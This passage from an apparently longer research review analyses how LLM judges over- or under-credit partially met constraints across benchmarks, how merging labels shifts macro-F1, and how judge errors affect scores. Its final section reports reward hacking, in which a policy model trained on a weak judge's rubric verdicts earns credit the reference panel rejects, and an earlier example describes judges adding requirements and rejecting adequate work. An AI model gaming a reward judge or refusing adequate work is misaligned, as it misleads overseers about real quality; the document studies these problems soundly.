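*The Ability of Large Language Models to Evaluate Constraint-Satisfaction in Agent Responses* (Madmoni, Zait and colleagues, 2024) seems to show the same preference for yes on single constraints. The study tested eight models on 405 numerical constraints on meal plans, schedules and workouts, such as a daily calorie limit. Humans labelled 59% of the constraints satisfied and the rest unsatisfied. Every model had a higher F1 on the satisfied constraints, although GPT-4o was nearly even, at 97.5% against 96.3%.

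Part of this gap is an artefact of F1. With two labels, every error counts once against each of them, so the more common label scores higher even if the judge is equally good at both. Recall is a fairer comparison, and it follows from the published scores:

| Judge, without examples | F1 satisfied | F1 unsatisfied | Recall satisfied | Recall unsatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 96.3% | 99% | 95% |
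| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.4% | 85.3% | 92% | 83% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86.4% | 81.1% | 85% | 84% |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.0% | 88.8% | 90% | 91% |
| Llama 3 8B | 82.4% | 78.1% | 77% | 86% |

Measured this way, five of the eight models were better at recognising satisfied constraints than unsatisfied ones, and three did the opposite. When the prompt contained two worked examples, all eight had higher recall on satisfied constraints. So the study is an early sign of over-crediting, but a weaker one than it appears from the F1 scores.

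Madmoni and colleagues propose, but did not test, the hypothesis that "positive distractors" may mislead judges. For example, a response might introduce a 2,000-calorie meal plan and then list meals that add up to more. The judge accepts the plan because the stated number matches the requirement, despite instructions to be sceptical and do its own sums.

### How the prompt defines partial

The MCJudgeBench prompt reserves partial for clear evidence, so a judge that detects a possible gap but can't identify it should answer yes or no instead. Partial verdicts would then be rare and mostly correct, and some of the missed partials would be labeled yes and others no. The rule could also explain some of the harsh verdicts, because a judge may answer no when it can't confirm that a fully met constraint is met.

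However, the human annotators followed nearly the same rule. If they and the judge interpreted "clear" in the same way, the rule would reduce the number of partials in both the gold labels and the verdicts without causing disagreement. So this explanation works only if judges apply the rule more strictly than people do. Lee and colleagues did not test that, because their alternative prompts kept the same label definitions.

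Prompts for other judges define the middle label much more broadly. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of factual completeness, instructs its judge to choose "partially meets" when an answer is vague or not specific enough. If the rubric requires a PhD focused on British and American naval history and the answer gives only "PhD in History", the requirement is partly met. A judge with the MCJudgeBench prompt might reasonably answer no, because the required focus is missing. The same judge could use "partial" often with one prompt and rarely with the other, while being equally able to spot the missing detail.

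### Incomplete checking

If a constraint requires a name and a date, a judge may find the name and mark the constraint as met without checking for the date. This error can only turn a partial into a yes, and it would be most common on compound constraints, which require several things at once. It also explains why judges do better on no than on partial, since a response with none of the required elements gives the judge nothing to find.

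*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* gives an example based on a real case. A coding assistant had a hidden instruction never to reveal secret keys and never to mention this rule to the user. When asked for a key, the assistant refused, but explained that it had a strict rule against exposing secrets. The criterion was whether the assistant avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The judge answered yes because the assistant had kept the key secret, overlooking that the explanation paraphrased the hidden instruction.

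In other errors in that benchmark, judges likewise overlooked required fields or tests that still had to be run. In some cases, though, judges added requirements that the criterion did not contain and rejected adequate work. Incomplete checking cannot cause those errors, but similar ones could explain GPT-5.2's harsh verdicts on MCJudgeBench.

Other studies also show signs of incomplete checking. Madmoni and colleagues examined the reasoning behind wrong verdicts and found that the judge had often missed relevant items or extracted irrelevant ones. This was the main fault in 16 of 48 errors by Gemini 1.5 Flash and five of 14 by GPT-4o. In the TREC study of citations, Thakur and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o missed unsupported claims at the end of a sentence, as it might if it stopped checking early.

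If judges check too little, reasoning should help, and it did raise macro-F1 for all four MCJudgeBench judges with a reasoning option. But the gain could also have come from a higher threshold for answering yes. Nobody seems to have measured whether the position of a missing element affects the verdict on a partly met constraint.

### Examples skewed towards acceptance

In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) tested whether the verdicts shown to a judge as examples change how readily it accepts answers. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, saw four examples with their verdicts, then accepted or rejected answers to questions about videos by comparing them with reference answers. The researchers varied the share of acceptances among the examples and kept the answers fixed. Two people labelled 200 answers from each of two datasets, and another language model settled their disagreements.

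| Acceptances among the four examples | Judge minus humans, NExT-QA | Judge minus humans, MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| One | +1.5 points | +0.5 points |
| Two (two different sets) | −1.0 and −1.5 points | −2.0 and +2.5 points |
| Three | +29.5 points | +19.5 points |

When three of the examples were acceptances, the judge accepted 86% of the NExT-QA answers, while the humans accepted 56.5%. It made 66 false acceptances and seven false rejections. Skewing the examples equally towards rejection did not lower its acceptance rate.

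Base rates alone don't easily explain this. If the judge were inferring the label mix from its examples, its odds should shift by a factor of three in either direction. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tends to accept, so examples with more acceptances strengthen that tendency, but those with more rejections must first offset it.

The researchers' results only partly fit this account. With balanced examples, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than the humans in three of four comparisons, so it had no visible lean toward acceptance for the rejections to overcome. Such a lean might exist in the model's internal scores for the two verdicts without affecting the overall acceptance rate, but the researchers did not record those scores.

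The asymmetry also rests on only one set of examples skewed each way, and the researchers used the same sets for both datasets. The set with three acceptances contained a different mix of question types. The judge was a small model that agreed poorly with the humans under every condition (kappas of 0.17 to 0.36), and it had no partial label. The experiment shows that a few labels in the prompt can greatly change a judge's leniency. But the MCJudgeBench prompt has no examples, so example labels cannot directly cause the over-crediting there.

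### A judge that used partial more often than people

The main evidence against a general tendency to read partial as yes comes from the 2024 TREC evaluation. In *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) studied answers of up to 400 words from 45 submissions. They split the content a good answer should contain into "nuggets", facts of about seven or eight words each. GPT-4o and human assessors labelled every nugget as fully supported, partially supported or not supported by the answer. The assessors worked for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that runs TREC, and did not see GPT-4o's labels.

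On 36 topics, GPT-4o had drafted the nuggets and an assessor had edited them. On the other 20, an assessor had written them from scratch. In both cases, GPT-4o and the assessor labelled the same nuggets:

| Nuggets | Labelled by | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafted by GPT-4o, edited by assessors | Assessors | 35.6% | 6.6% | 57.9% |
| | GPT-4o | 27.2% | 18.7% | 54.1% |
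| Written by assessors | Assessors | 33.6% | 3.5% | 62.9% |
| | GPT-4o | 24.6% | 17.6% | 57.8% |

GPT-4o assigned the partial support label almost three times as often as the assessors did on the edited nuggets, and five times as often on the human-written ones. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o was somewhat stricter than the assessors, because its label was lower than theirs more often than it was higher.

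GPT-4o was only slightly stricter than the assessors on the edited nuggets. The assessors chose full support for 35.6% of the pairs, and GPT-4o agreed on 23.8% and gave a lower label on the other 11.8%. The assessors chose no support for 57.9%, and GPT-4o agreed on 47.6% and gave a higher label on the other 10.3%. Its labels therefore moved towards the middle from both ends. For example, one answer said that African rulers had received economic benefits in exchange for slaves, and GPT-4o gave partial support to the nugget that they had exchanged slaves for firearms.

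This is strong evidence against base rates as a general explanation. The assessors found only 3.5% to 6.6% of nuggets partially supported, a share about as low as in MCJudgeBench. A judge that maximised agreement with the assessors would have used the partial label even less often than they did. General leniency is no better an explanation, because GPT-4o withheld full support from a third of the nuggets that the assessors judged fully supported.

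The result doesn't directly contradict Lee and colleagues, who describe what judges do with gold partials, while the table above counts all partial verdicts. On 27.2 − 23.8 = 3.4% of the edited pairs, GPT-4o chose full support and the assessor did not. Even if the assessor had labelled all of these partial, GPT-4o would have raised only about half of the assessor's partials, which made up 6.6% of the edited pairs, to full support.

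Pradeep and colleagues caution that another model or prompt might behave differently. They also had only one set of human labels, so they could not say whether GPT-4o differed from an assessor more than two assessors would differ from each other. The assessors may also be at fault, as with the citation labels from the same evaluation. The nugget method dates from 2003, when assessors decided only whether an answer contained a fact, and this tradition may have made the assessors in this evaluation reluctant to use a middle label.

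### What differs between the two benchmarks

Nearly everything that could matter changes between MCJudgeBench and the nugget study:

| | MCJudgeBench | TREC 2024 nuggets |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Check a requirement of any kind | Find a short fact in an answer |
| Most common human label | Yes, 85% | No support, 58% to 63% |
| When to use partial | Only with clear evidence | When the answer partially captures the nugget |
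| Judge's role in the prompt | Strict evaluator | Assistant that labels nuggets |
| Judge | Seven models, not including GPT-4o | GPT-4o |

The citation study by Thakur and colleagues used the same model in the same evaluation, but there GPT-4o was usually more generous than the assessor when they disagreed. So GPT-4o is neither lenient nor strict in general. In both studies, though, it used partial support more often than the assessors did, and both prompts defined partial support without demanding clear evidence. This suggests that the wording is an important influence on how often judges use the label. However, this is only a comparison across studies, and a tendency specific to GPT-4o would produce the same pattern.

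The wording explains less about why the misses lean towards yes. When GPT-4o failed to recognise a partially supported sentence in the citation study, it chose full support 78% of the time. In the number theory contest described by Sorani and colleagues, judges that missed a partial proof called it correct about twice as often as they said it had major issues. In both cases the judges recognised more partials than they marked yes, unlike most judges on MCJudgeBench, but their misses still went mainly towards the better label. Incomplete checking would produce this pattern under any definition of partial. It probably explains the direction of the misses better than any other single factor, while the wording and the judge's own cutoff would affect how many there are.

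### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could extend the deletion test suggested by Chen and colleagues' work. They would start with responses that fully meet a constraint that requires four facts, then delete one fact to create a partial or all four to create a clear no. This would remove most doubts about the gold labels, and the number of partials would no longer depend on how often a model fails. They could then change one thing at a time on the same responses.

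The prompt could tell the judge that about 5% of constraints are partly met, or about 50%. If base rates affect its verdicts, the judge should recognise more of the partly met constraints when told 50%, but also mark more of the fully met ones as partial.

A judge may miss partial cases because the prompt defines "partial" too narrowly. To test this, one prompt could require clear evidence for partial, and another could allow partial for any incomplete answer. If the narrow definition is responsible, the broader wording should lead the judge to correctly label as partial some cases it had labeled yes and some it had labeled no.

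If a judge stops checking early, it should miss the deletion more often when the deleted fact is the last of the four the constraint asks for than when it is the first. It should also improve a lot if the prompt makes it quote the evidence for each fact before giving a verdict.

The judge could also give a probability for each label. In the example with the vague sentence, a judge that noticed the problem but followed the base rates would give "partial" a probability of 37%, while a judge that never looked for the fourth fact would give "partial" a probability near zero.

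If none of these changes made much difference and the judge also accepted some responses with all four facts deleted, the remaining explanation would be general leniency. The untouched responses are needed too, because a change that makes the judge recognise more partials may only be making it harsher. A harsh judge can mark down many fully met constraints, as GPT-5.2 did.

Each condition would need about 93 independent examples labeled partial to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in recall on partial from 30% to 50%. That is almost three times as many as MCJudgeBench contains. Using the same responses in every condition would probably reduce the number needed.

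## Scoring with two labels, three labels or smaller constraints

If judges are bad at recognizing partial satisfaction, the obvious remedy is to drop the "partial" label. In two benchmarks that grade research reports written by AI agents, judges agreed with people much better on two labels than on three.

*ResearchRubrics* has 101 research requests and 2,593 criteria, all written by people. Three commercial agents answered every request, which produced 303 reports. Nine experts and three LLM judges then marked each criterion satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. The two-label scores come from the same verdicts, with partially satisfied counted as not satisfied. Huang and colleagues did the same with the 3,695 human-labelled pairs in DRBench Pro.

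| Benchmark | Judge | Macro-F1, three labels | Macro-F1, two labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchRubrics | GPT-5 | 0.54–0.55 | 0.72–0.73 |
| ResearchRubrics | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.72–0.74 |
| ResearchRubrics | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56–0.57 | 0.72–0.76 |
| DRBench Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.806 | 0.893 |
| DRBench Pro | Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.718 | 0.840 |
| DRBench Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.630 | 0.865 |

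The ranges cover the three agents' reports. *ResearchRubrics* concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell agents apart. Its scores give this some support, since the three agents rank in the same order with two labels as with three, and the best leads the worst by 13 points with two labels and 11 with three. Huang and colleagues cite this result alongside their own, and they count partial as not covered in DRBench Pro's final scores.

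LLM judges can agree very closely with human graders on two labels when the criteria are narrow and a written rule covers partly met ones. For *SWE Atlas*, a benchmark for coding agents, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) had software engineers write criteria that each check one thing. They removed any criterion that at least two of three reviewers found invalid, over-prescriptive or ambiguous, and told the judge to answer no if the response misses any part of a criterion. On 200 human-graded verdicts, macro-F1 was 0.89 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.92 for GPT-5 and 0.94 for Claude Opus 4.5. *SWE Atlas* has no three-label version for comparison, so the high agreement may be due more to the careful criteria than to the number of labels.

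Two labels without such a rule can go badly, as with the overly strict judges in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*.

### What merging labels does to macro-F1

*ResearchRubrics* and DRBench Pro both had the judge choose among three labels and merged two of them afterwards. The higher two-label scores therefore come from counting the same verdicts differently, not from asking the judge to choose between two labels.

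Take the invented partial-as-yes judge, which scores 0.657 with three labels. If partial counts as no, there are 98 unmet constraints, of which the judge found 65:

F1 for not met = 2 × 65 / (98 + 65) = 0.798

macro-F1 = (0.971 + 0.798) / 2 = 0.884

If partial counts as yes, the judge has made no errors at all and scores 1.000. Not one of its 653 verdicts has changed.

The next table adds the half-recall judge and a new one, which marks every partial no and is otherwise perfect.

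| Judge | Three labels | Partial merged with no | Partial merged with yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial-as-yes | 0.657 | 0.884 | 1.000 |
| Partial-as-no | 0.599 | 1.000 | 0.884 |
| Half-recall | 0.796 | 0.873 | 1.000 |

Merging partial with yes hides the error that Lee and colleagues found in most judges. Merging partial with no keeps that error visible but does not penalise a judge for marking partly met constraints as not met. It also reverses the order of the first and third judges. The half-recall judge scores well above the judge that recognises no partial cases when there are three labels, but slightly below it when partial counts as no, because its false partials then count as fully met constraints marked not met.

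A similar reversal happened in DRBench Pro. Qwen 3.8 Max beat DeepSeek V4 Pro by almost nine points with three labels and lost to it by 2.5 with two. The published scores reveal roughly where the two judges differ. Merging partial with no leaves the yes label alone, so the F1 for yes is the same in both schemes. The two-label score limits how low that F1 can be, and the three-label score then limits what remains for no and partial. For DeepSeek:

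F1 for yes ≥ 2 × 0.865 − 1 = 0.730

F1 for no + F1 for partial = 3 × 0.630 − F1 for yes, which lies between 0.890 and 1.160

The average of DeepSeek's F1 scores on "no" and "partial" is therefore between 0.45 and 0.58. The same steps give 0.58 to 0.74 for Qwen and 0.71 to 0.82 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. So DeepSeek is good at telling satisfied criteria from the rest but poor at telling "partial" from "no". This hardly matters for a benchmark that counts both as uncovered, and DeepSeek is a better choice than Qwen there. Qwen is the better choice for finding which criteria a report partly covered.

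Part of the gain also comes from having fewer labels. Random guessing scores about 0.33 on three labels and 0.5 on two. Averaged over judges and agents, the *ResearchRubrics* scores are 0.545 on three labels and 0.730 on two. The three-label score is 32% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. A judge equally far along on two labels would score 0.66, so having fewer labels could alone account for about 11 of the 18.5 points. This estimate is rough because the score for guessing depends on the mix of labels.

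Merging labels doesn't necessarily raise macro-F1. The invented no-as-yes judge, which recognises every partial but passes 33 outright violations, falls from 0.877 to 0.816 when partial counts as yes, because merging removes the label it scores best on. The consistent rises in both benchmarks therefore suggest that partial was a weak label there. They don't establish that a judge asked for two labels would make better decisions, because it might not assign partly met criteria to the same label as the researchers did.

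Some criteria in *ResearchRubrics* describe faults, such as a factual error, and carry negative weight. A report that partly commits a fault receives half the penalty with three labels, but no penalty when partial is merged into not satisfied. Merging therefore lowers the score for partly covered content but raises it for partial faults.

### Reasons to keep partial

If a constraint requires four facts, a model that used to omit all of them and now omits only one has improved. But if partial satisfaction counts as "no", its score on that constraint won't change until it includes all four. A developer comparing the two versions would see no progress and might abandon a change that was working.

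The partial label also helps to diagnose the judge. The partial-as-yes judge overlooks missing details, while the no-as-yes judge approves outright violations. Merging partial with no hides this difference because both judges then have the same confusion matrix, with 65 of the 98 unmet constraints found and the other 33 passed.

A third label need not reduce agreement by much. The judges in *SLR-Eval* had three labels, the third of which separates criteria that a response contradicts from those it simply fails to satisfy. Across 39,698 response-criterion pairs, two LLM judgments agreed on 94.1% with two labels and on 92.3% with three. Splitting a label can never raise agreement, and here it lowered it by only 1.8 points. However, these figures compare models with one another rather than with people, and "contradicted" is probably easier to recognise than "partly satisfied".

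Noise from an unreliable label is a serious concern when the judge's partial verdicts feed into a score, but the harm depends on the direction of the mistakes. Of the half-recall judge's partial verdicts, 37% fall on partly met constraints and 63% on fully met ones. If a partly met constraint is worth half a mark, those constraints should score 0.81 on average, so giving each one 0.5 is too harsh and giving each one 0 is much worse.

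The judges that Sorani and colleagues tested on number theory proofs wrongly labeled both correct proofs and proofs with major issues as partial. More than 60% of their partial verdicts were wrong, yet the proofs that received them deserved between 0.44 and 0.48 on average, close to the half mark. An author can't use such verdicts to find which proof needs a small repair, but they work well enough for an average over many proofs.

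The easiest policy is to collect three labels and merge them later if necessary, since nobody can recover partial verdicts from a dataset that recorded only yes and no. Huang and colleagues kept the original three-label verdicts for DRBench Pro even though their metrics use two labels.

### Splitting a compound constraint

Researchers can also remove many partial cases by making the constraints smaller. One MCJudgeBench instruction asks for a floor plan drawn with underscores and vertical bars. The last of its five constraints is that the text depict an apartment with two bedrooms, two bathrooms, a living room and a kitchen. Suppose that a plan meets the first four constraints and has every required room except the second bathroom. The fifth constraint is then partly met. It can be split into four checks:

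| Check | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Are there two bedrooms? | Yes |
| Are there two bathrooms? | No |
| Is there a living room? | Yes |
| Is there a kitchen? | Yes |

Every check has a plain answer, and the developer learns which room is missing. But the split also changes how much the rooms count. They made up one fifth of the score before, and with eight equally weighted checks they make up half of it:

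| Scoring rule | Score for the plan |
|---|---|
| Five constraints, half a mark for partial | 4.5 / 5 = 0.90 |
| Five constraints, partial counted as no | 4 / 5 = 0.80 |
| Eight equally weighted checks | 7 / 8 = 0.875 |
| Four constraints, plus four checks sharing the fifth one's weight | (4 + 3/4) / 5 = 0.95 |

The last rule keeps the original weights. A user who needs all the rooms can instead count the fifth constraint as met only if all four checks are met, which gives the strict score of 0.80 and still records the missing bathroom.

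Splitting can also make one fault count several times. In the MCJudgeBench example of the video game rating, the response leaves out the explanation and so fails three of its five constraints, for a score of 0.40. If the benchmark had treated the explanation, its length and its tone as one constraint, the response would have met two of three and scored 0.67. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian Portuguese chats, describes an earlier method that deals with this by splitting coarse criteria and then deleting any resulting criteria that overlap or conflict. The method's developers found that the refined criteria made judges more accurate, but *Prosa* did not use the method.

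A less obvious cost is that errors accumulate. Let a judge be right on each single check 95% of the time, independently. If a constraint has four parts and the response meets all of them, the judge gets all four checks right only 0.95⁴ = 81% of the time. In the other 19% of cases at least one check fails wrongly, and the constraint looks partly met. Now suppose that every constraint in MCJudgeBench had four parts, with one part missing in each partial and all four missing in each no:

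| Accuracy on a single check | Partials recognised | False partials | F1 partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 32 of 33 | 115 | 0.35 |
| 99% | 33 of 33 | 24 | 0.73 |

At 95%, splitting finds nearly every partial but has a lower F1 than the half-recall judge's 0.43. Most real constraints have fewer than four parts, and a judge's errors on related checks are unlikely to be independent, so splitting would do less harm in practice. Still, it replaces one difficult judgment with several easier ones, and it works only if the judge gets nearly all of them right. Even on the narrow criteria of *SWE Atlas*, the best judge's macro-F1 against human labels was 0.94, although human error may explain some of the disagreement.

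It also matters whether the judge splits the constraint or the answer. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, asked judges to choose one of three labels for how well a reference supports an answer. One design had the judge break the answer into single claims, and another gave it an equally detailed rubric for the whole answer. On the two datasets where the label depends on completeness, the whole-answer rubric was more accurate with every judge and used fewer tokens. This makes sense because a list of an answer's claims has no entry for a fact the answer omits. To find a missing date, the judge has to split the constraint and look for each part in the answer.

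The order reversed on 60 answers that one person labelled by a looser standard than strict completeness. The sample is small, but the result fits the same reasoning. Overall accuracy doesn't show how well these judges did on any single label.

Some constraints, such as a formal tone or an explanation clear enough for a beginner, have no natural parts to check separately. A judge could grade the tone of each paragraph, but then a letter of ten short paragraphs would get ten checks and the same text in two long paragraphs would get two. Splitting also doesn't make a criterion objective. Han and Kim had 75 sub-criteria across their three datasets, and their editor model classified none as checkable by a computer program instead of the judge.

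Such constraints aren't necessarily the ones judges get wrong most often, at least with two labels. *RubricEval* broke down the accuracy of four judges by type of criterion. Three of them did better on style and tone than they did overall. Most were weaker on keeping to a role or persona and on general quality requirements, but also on format, which can often be split or checked by a program.

### Rewording the criteria

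*ResearchRubrics* tested two changes to the wording of its criteria. The first added short bracketed examples, such as a relevant study or the name of a policy. Agreement between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts rose for all three agents, by 2.5 to 3.6 points of macro-F1 with three labels and by 1.2 to 2.8 with two. The slightly larger gains with three labels could mean that the examples clarified what counts as partial, but macro-F1 alone can't confirm that.

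In the second change, a language model rewrote and expanded every criterion. Macro-F1 fell by 15 to 19 points with three labels, to between 0.37 and 0.42, and by 19 to 22 points with two, to between 0.51 and 0.56. These scores are not far above guessing. The paper attributes the drop to changes in the criteria's meaning. The experts' labels were probably based on the original wording. If so, a judge that correctly applied a criterion whose meaning had changed would be scored as wrong.

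Han and Kim's editor model did not cause this damage, perhaps because it edited only selected clauses. Their datasets and measure of agreement also differed, so the results are only loosely comparable.

### One constraint at a time, and with reasons

The judges in MCJudgeBench labelled all of a response's constraints in one call. *RubricEval* compared this with a separate call for each criterion, with and without a written explanation before the verdict. The scores are balanced accuracy on met and not met:

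| How the judge worked | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole checklist, verdicts only | 61.0% | 63.4% |
| Whole checklist, explanations first | 69.9% | 70.4% |
| One criterion per call, verdict only | 69.0% | 75.5% |
| One criterion per call, explanation first | 77.4% | 82.2% |

Both judges did better when they marked one criterion at a time and when they explained their marks. These changes also brought different judges' scores closer together. Three judges graded the same model's responses to another benchmark, and the scores they gave it ranged from 55% to 80% when they marked whole checklists without explanations, and from 62% to 74% when they marked single criteria with explanations.

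The advantage of single calls is probably smaller than it looks here, because of how the researchers built the test. Four models first graded whole checklists, and the researchers kept only the criteria on which the models disagreed. The same models then graded those criteria one at a time and gave reasons. Where they now agreed, their verdict became the gold label. For the remaining criteria, two other models read the reasons and supplied the label if they agreed. The selection therefore favours cases where checklist grading is unreliable, and many of the labels come from single calls, the method that scored better. Two people who checked 160 labels agreed with 85% of them.

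Even so, *RubricEval* takes some of its criteria from InFoBench and ComplexBench, the two sources of MCJudgeBench, so the judges in MCJudgeBench might well have scored higher with separate calls. That would have required 653 calls instead of 141. *RubricEval* has no partial label, so its results don't show whether the judges would also have recognised more partials.

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also found that grading criteria together lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. The smaller of their two judges, Qwen2.5-3B, accepted more criteria at every position in the list when grading them together, especially in the early and middle positions. The larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, changed much less. Checklist grading may therefore add to over-crediting in small judges such as Llama 3.2 3B, although two-label data can't show whether the extra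 acceptances fell on partly met criteria.

The evidence on explanations is less clear. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that judges were most accurate in five of eight settings when they wrote the explanation after the verdict, rather than before it or not at all. Judges that explained afterward accepted more criteria than those that explained first, both correctly and incorrectly. The researchers suggest that a bad explanation can lead a weak judge to the wrong verdict. Of these studies, only the one by Lee and colleagues tested reasoning with a partial label, and its averages don't show the results for that label separately.

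### Ratings from 0 to 10

A judge can also have many middle labels instead of none. Zhang, Li and colleagues compared true/false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10, where 0 means no match, 10 means the response fully satisfies the criterion, and anything between means partial satisfaction. The prompt required the judge to identify what was missing for any rating below 10.

They used both kinds of verdict as rewards in reinforcement learning. A small language model wrote eight responses to each medical or scientific question, the judge graded them, and the training method, GRPO, reinforced the responses that scored above the others. If all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight training settings, because they can separate two responses that a true-or-false verdict would both label false.

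A stronger model then scored the trained models on test questions. Those trained on ratings did better in 10 of 16 comparisons. This is weak evidence, since two equally good methods would produce a result at least that favourable 23% of the time. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, however, the models trained on ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons. Each trained model was scored on two tests, so the 16 comparisons come from only eight pairs of models.

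With GPT-OSS-20B, ratings were less accurate than true/false verdicts in all four settings, even though they usually produced better models. But the two accuracies aren't measured in quite the same way. A true/false verdict is either right or wrong, while a rating loses a tenth of a point for every step between it and the reference, so a 9 instead of a 10 still earns 0.9. The reference for verdicts is the majority vote of three stronger models, and the reference for ratings is the average of those models' ratings.

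None of those references came from people, and none marked a criterion as partly met, as MCJudgeBench defines it. The experiment therefore supports using finer grades as a training signal, but it did not measure whether the judge gave the middle ratings to the responses that deserved them. A rating of 6 breaks ties equally well whether the response meets the criterion fully or only in part.

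## What over-crediting does to scores and to trained models

A judge that marked every partly met constraint in MCJudgeBench as fully met would raise the average score by only 2.5 points. But if a response had to fully meet every constraint to pass, the same mistakes could let up to 23% of responses pass wrongly.

### Averages and all-or-nothing scores

*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026), a study of training models to follow instructions, describes both ways of scoring. The Constraint Satisfaction Rate averages over constraints. A benchmark with three labels can adapt it by giving half a mark for each partly met constraint. On the gold labels that Lee and colleagues collected, this gives:

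average with correct verdicts = (555 + 0.5 × 33) / 653 = 0.875

average with every partial read as yes = (555 + 33) / 653 = 0.900

The All-or-Nothing rule passes a response only if it satisfies every constraint. One partly met constraint should then fail the whole response, so a judge that reads it as yes can turn a fail into a pass. The damage is greatest if the 33 partials are in 33 different responses that have no other fault:

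| Split | Average, correct verdicts | Average, partials read as yes | Most responses passed wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.935 | 0.954 | 5 of 48 (10%) |
| Hard | 0.890 | 0.908 | 12 of 52 (23%) |
| Complex | 0.806 | 0.849 | 16 of 41 (39%) |
| All | 0.875 | 0.900 | 33 of 141 (23%) |

When a judge counts a partially satisfied constraint as fully satisfied, the average score gains half a mark out of 653, or 0.08 percentage points. The all-or-nothing score can gain one response out of 141, or 0.71 points, about nine times as much. The difference grows with the number of constraints per response. In a response with ten constraints, one such error raises the average by 0.05 but can raise the all-or-nothing score from 0 to 1.

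The real number of wrong passes is probably below 33. A response that also violates another constraint fails no matter how the judge scores the partial, and a response with several partials counts as at most one wrong pass. If the 33 partials came from 11 responses with three each, the judge would wrongly pass at most 11 responses, or 8%.

Some benchmarks use the strict rule. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li et al., 2025) used o3-mini to check each criterion for more than 1,600 conversations and passed a response only if it met every criterion. The conversations average six to ten criteria, depending on the category. With that many, harsh mistakes add up, as they do when a constraint is split into several checks. A judge that independently fails 2% of fully met criteria would fail 13% of perfect responses with seven criteria but lower their average score by only 2%.

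Under-crediting can also hide over-crediting in an average. The invented half-recall judge reads half of the partials as yes, which adds 8.25 marks, but it also rates about 28 fully met constraints as partial, which removes 13.9. Its average is 0.867, slightly below the correct 0.875. GPT-5.2 without reasoning marked down at least 72 fully met constraints, which would remove at least 36 marks, more than twice what reading every partial as yes could add. Wrong passes and wrong fails can also cancel out in an all-or-nothing pass rate, even though each gives a whole response the wrong result.

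### How much of a published score comes from partial verdicts

*ResearchRubrics* weights its criteria from −5 to 5 and divides the weighted sum by the total of the positive weights. It reports scores with half credit for partially satisfied criteria and with no credit for them, and the difference shows how much the half credit changes the score.

| Research agent | Half credit | No credit for partial | If every partial counted in full |
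|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 0.677 | 0.615 | 0.739 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.664 | 0.597 | 0.731 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 0.566 | 0.487 | 0.645 |

Half marks contribute 0.062 to Gemini's score, or 9% of it, so criteria worth at least 12.4% of the positive weight must have received a partial verdict. The true share may be higher, because half penalties for partly committed faults cancel some of the half marks. The last column, which follows from the other two, shows the score a judge would give if it marked all those partially satisfied criteria as satisfied. Gemini's score varies by more than 12 points between the harshest and the most generous treatment of partial verdicts.

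Perplexity's agent scores lowest and depends most on partial verdicts, which provide 14% of its score. Full credit for them would cut Gemini's lead over it from 11 points to about nine, so over-crediting partial satisfaction favors a system that often leaves requirements half done. It could also affect the order of the top two. Gemini leads OpenAI by 0.013, and OpenAI would overtake it if slightly more than a fifth of Gemini's half marks were undeserved and all of OpenAI's were deserved. An error of that size is quite possible, because judges and experts agreed poorly on the three labels in this benchmark.

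### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

A benchmark score is calculated once, but in reinforcement learning the judge's verdicts become the reward and change the model. The model can then raise its reward without doing better at the intended task, which is called reward hacking. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the gain from such training was real in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

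The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and a training judge marked each criterion in that prompt's own rubric as met or not met. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met. In each domain, one run used GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one, with all other settings the same.

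A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded responses with the same rubrics and the same prompt, but its verdicts never affected the training. Before training began, the researchers compared both judges with the panel's majority vote on 1,000 prompts per domain:

| Training judge | Domain | Agreement with panel | Wrongly credited | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
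| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

These are shares of all criteria, which makes GPT-4o-mini look more dependable than it was. The untrained medical model earned about 25% of the available reward from the panel. If the panel also accepted about 25% of the criteria in this comparison, GPT-4o-mini correctly credited 18.2% of them and incorrectly credited 10.3%. In that case, more than a third of its credits were wrong, despite 83% agreement.

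Mahmoud and colleagues tracked the problem with an exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, they graded the model's responses to 300 test prompts and found the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members rejected:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

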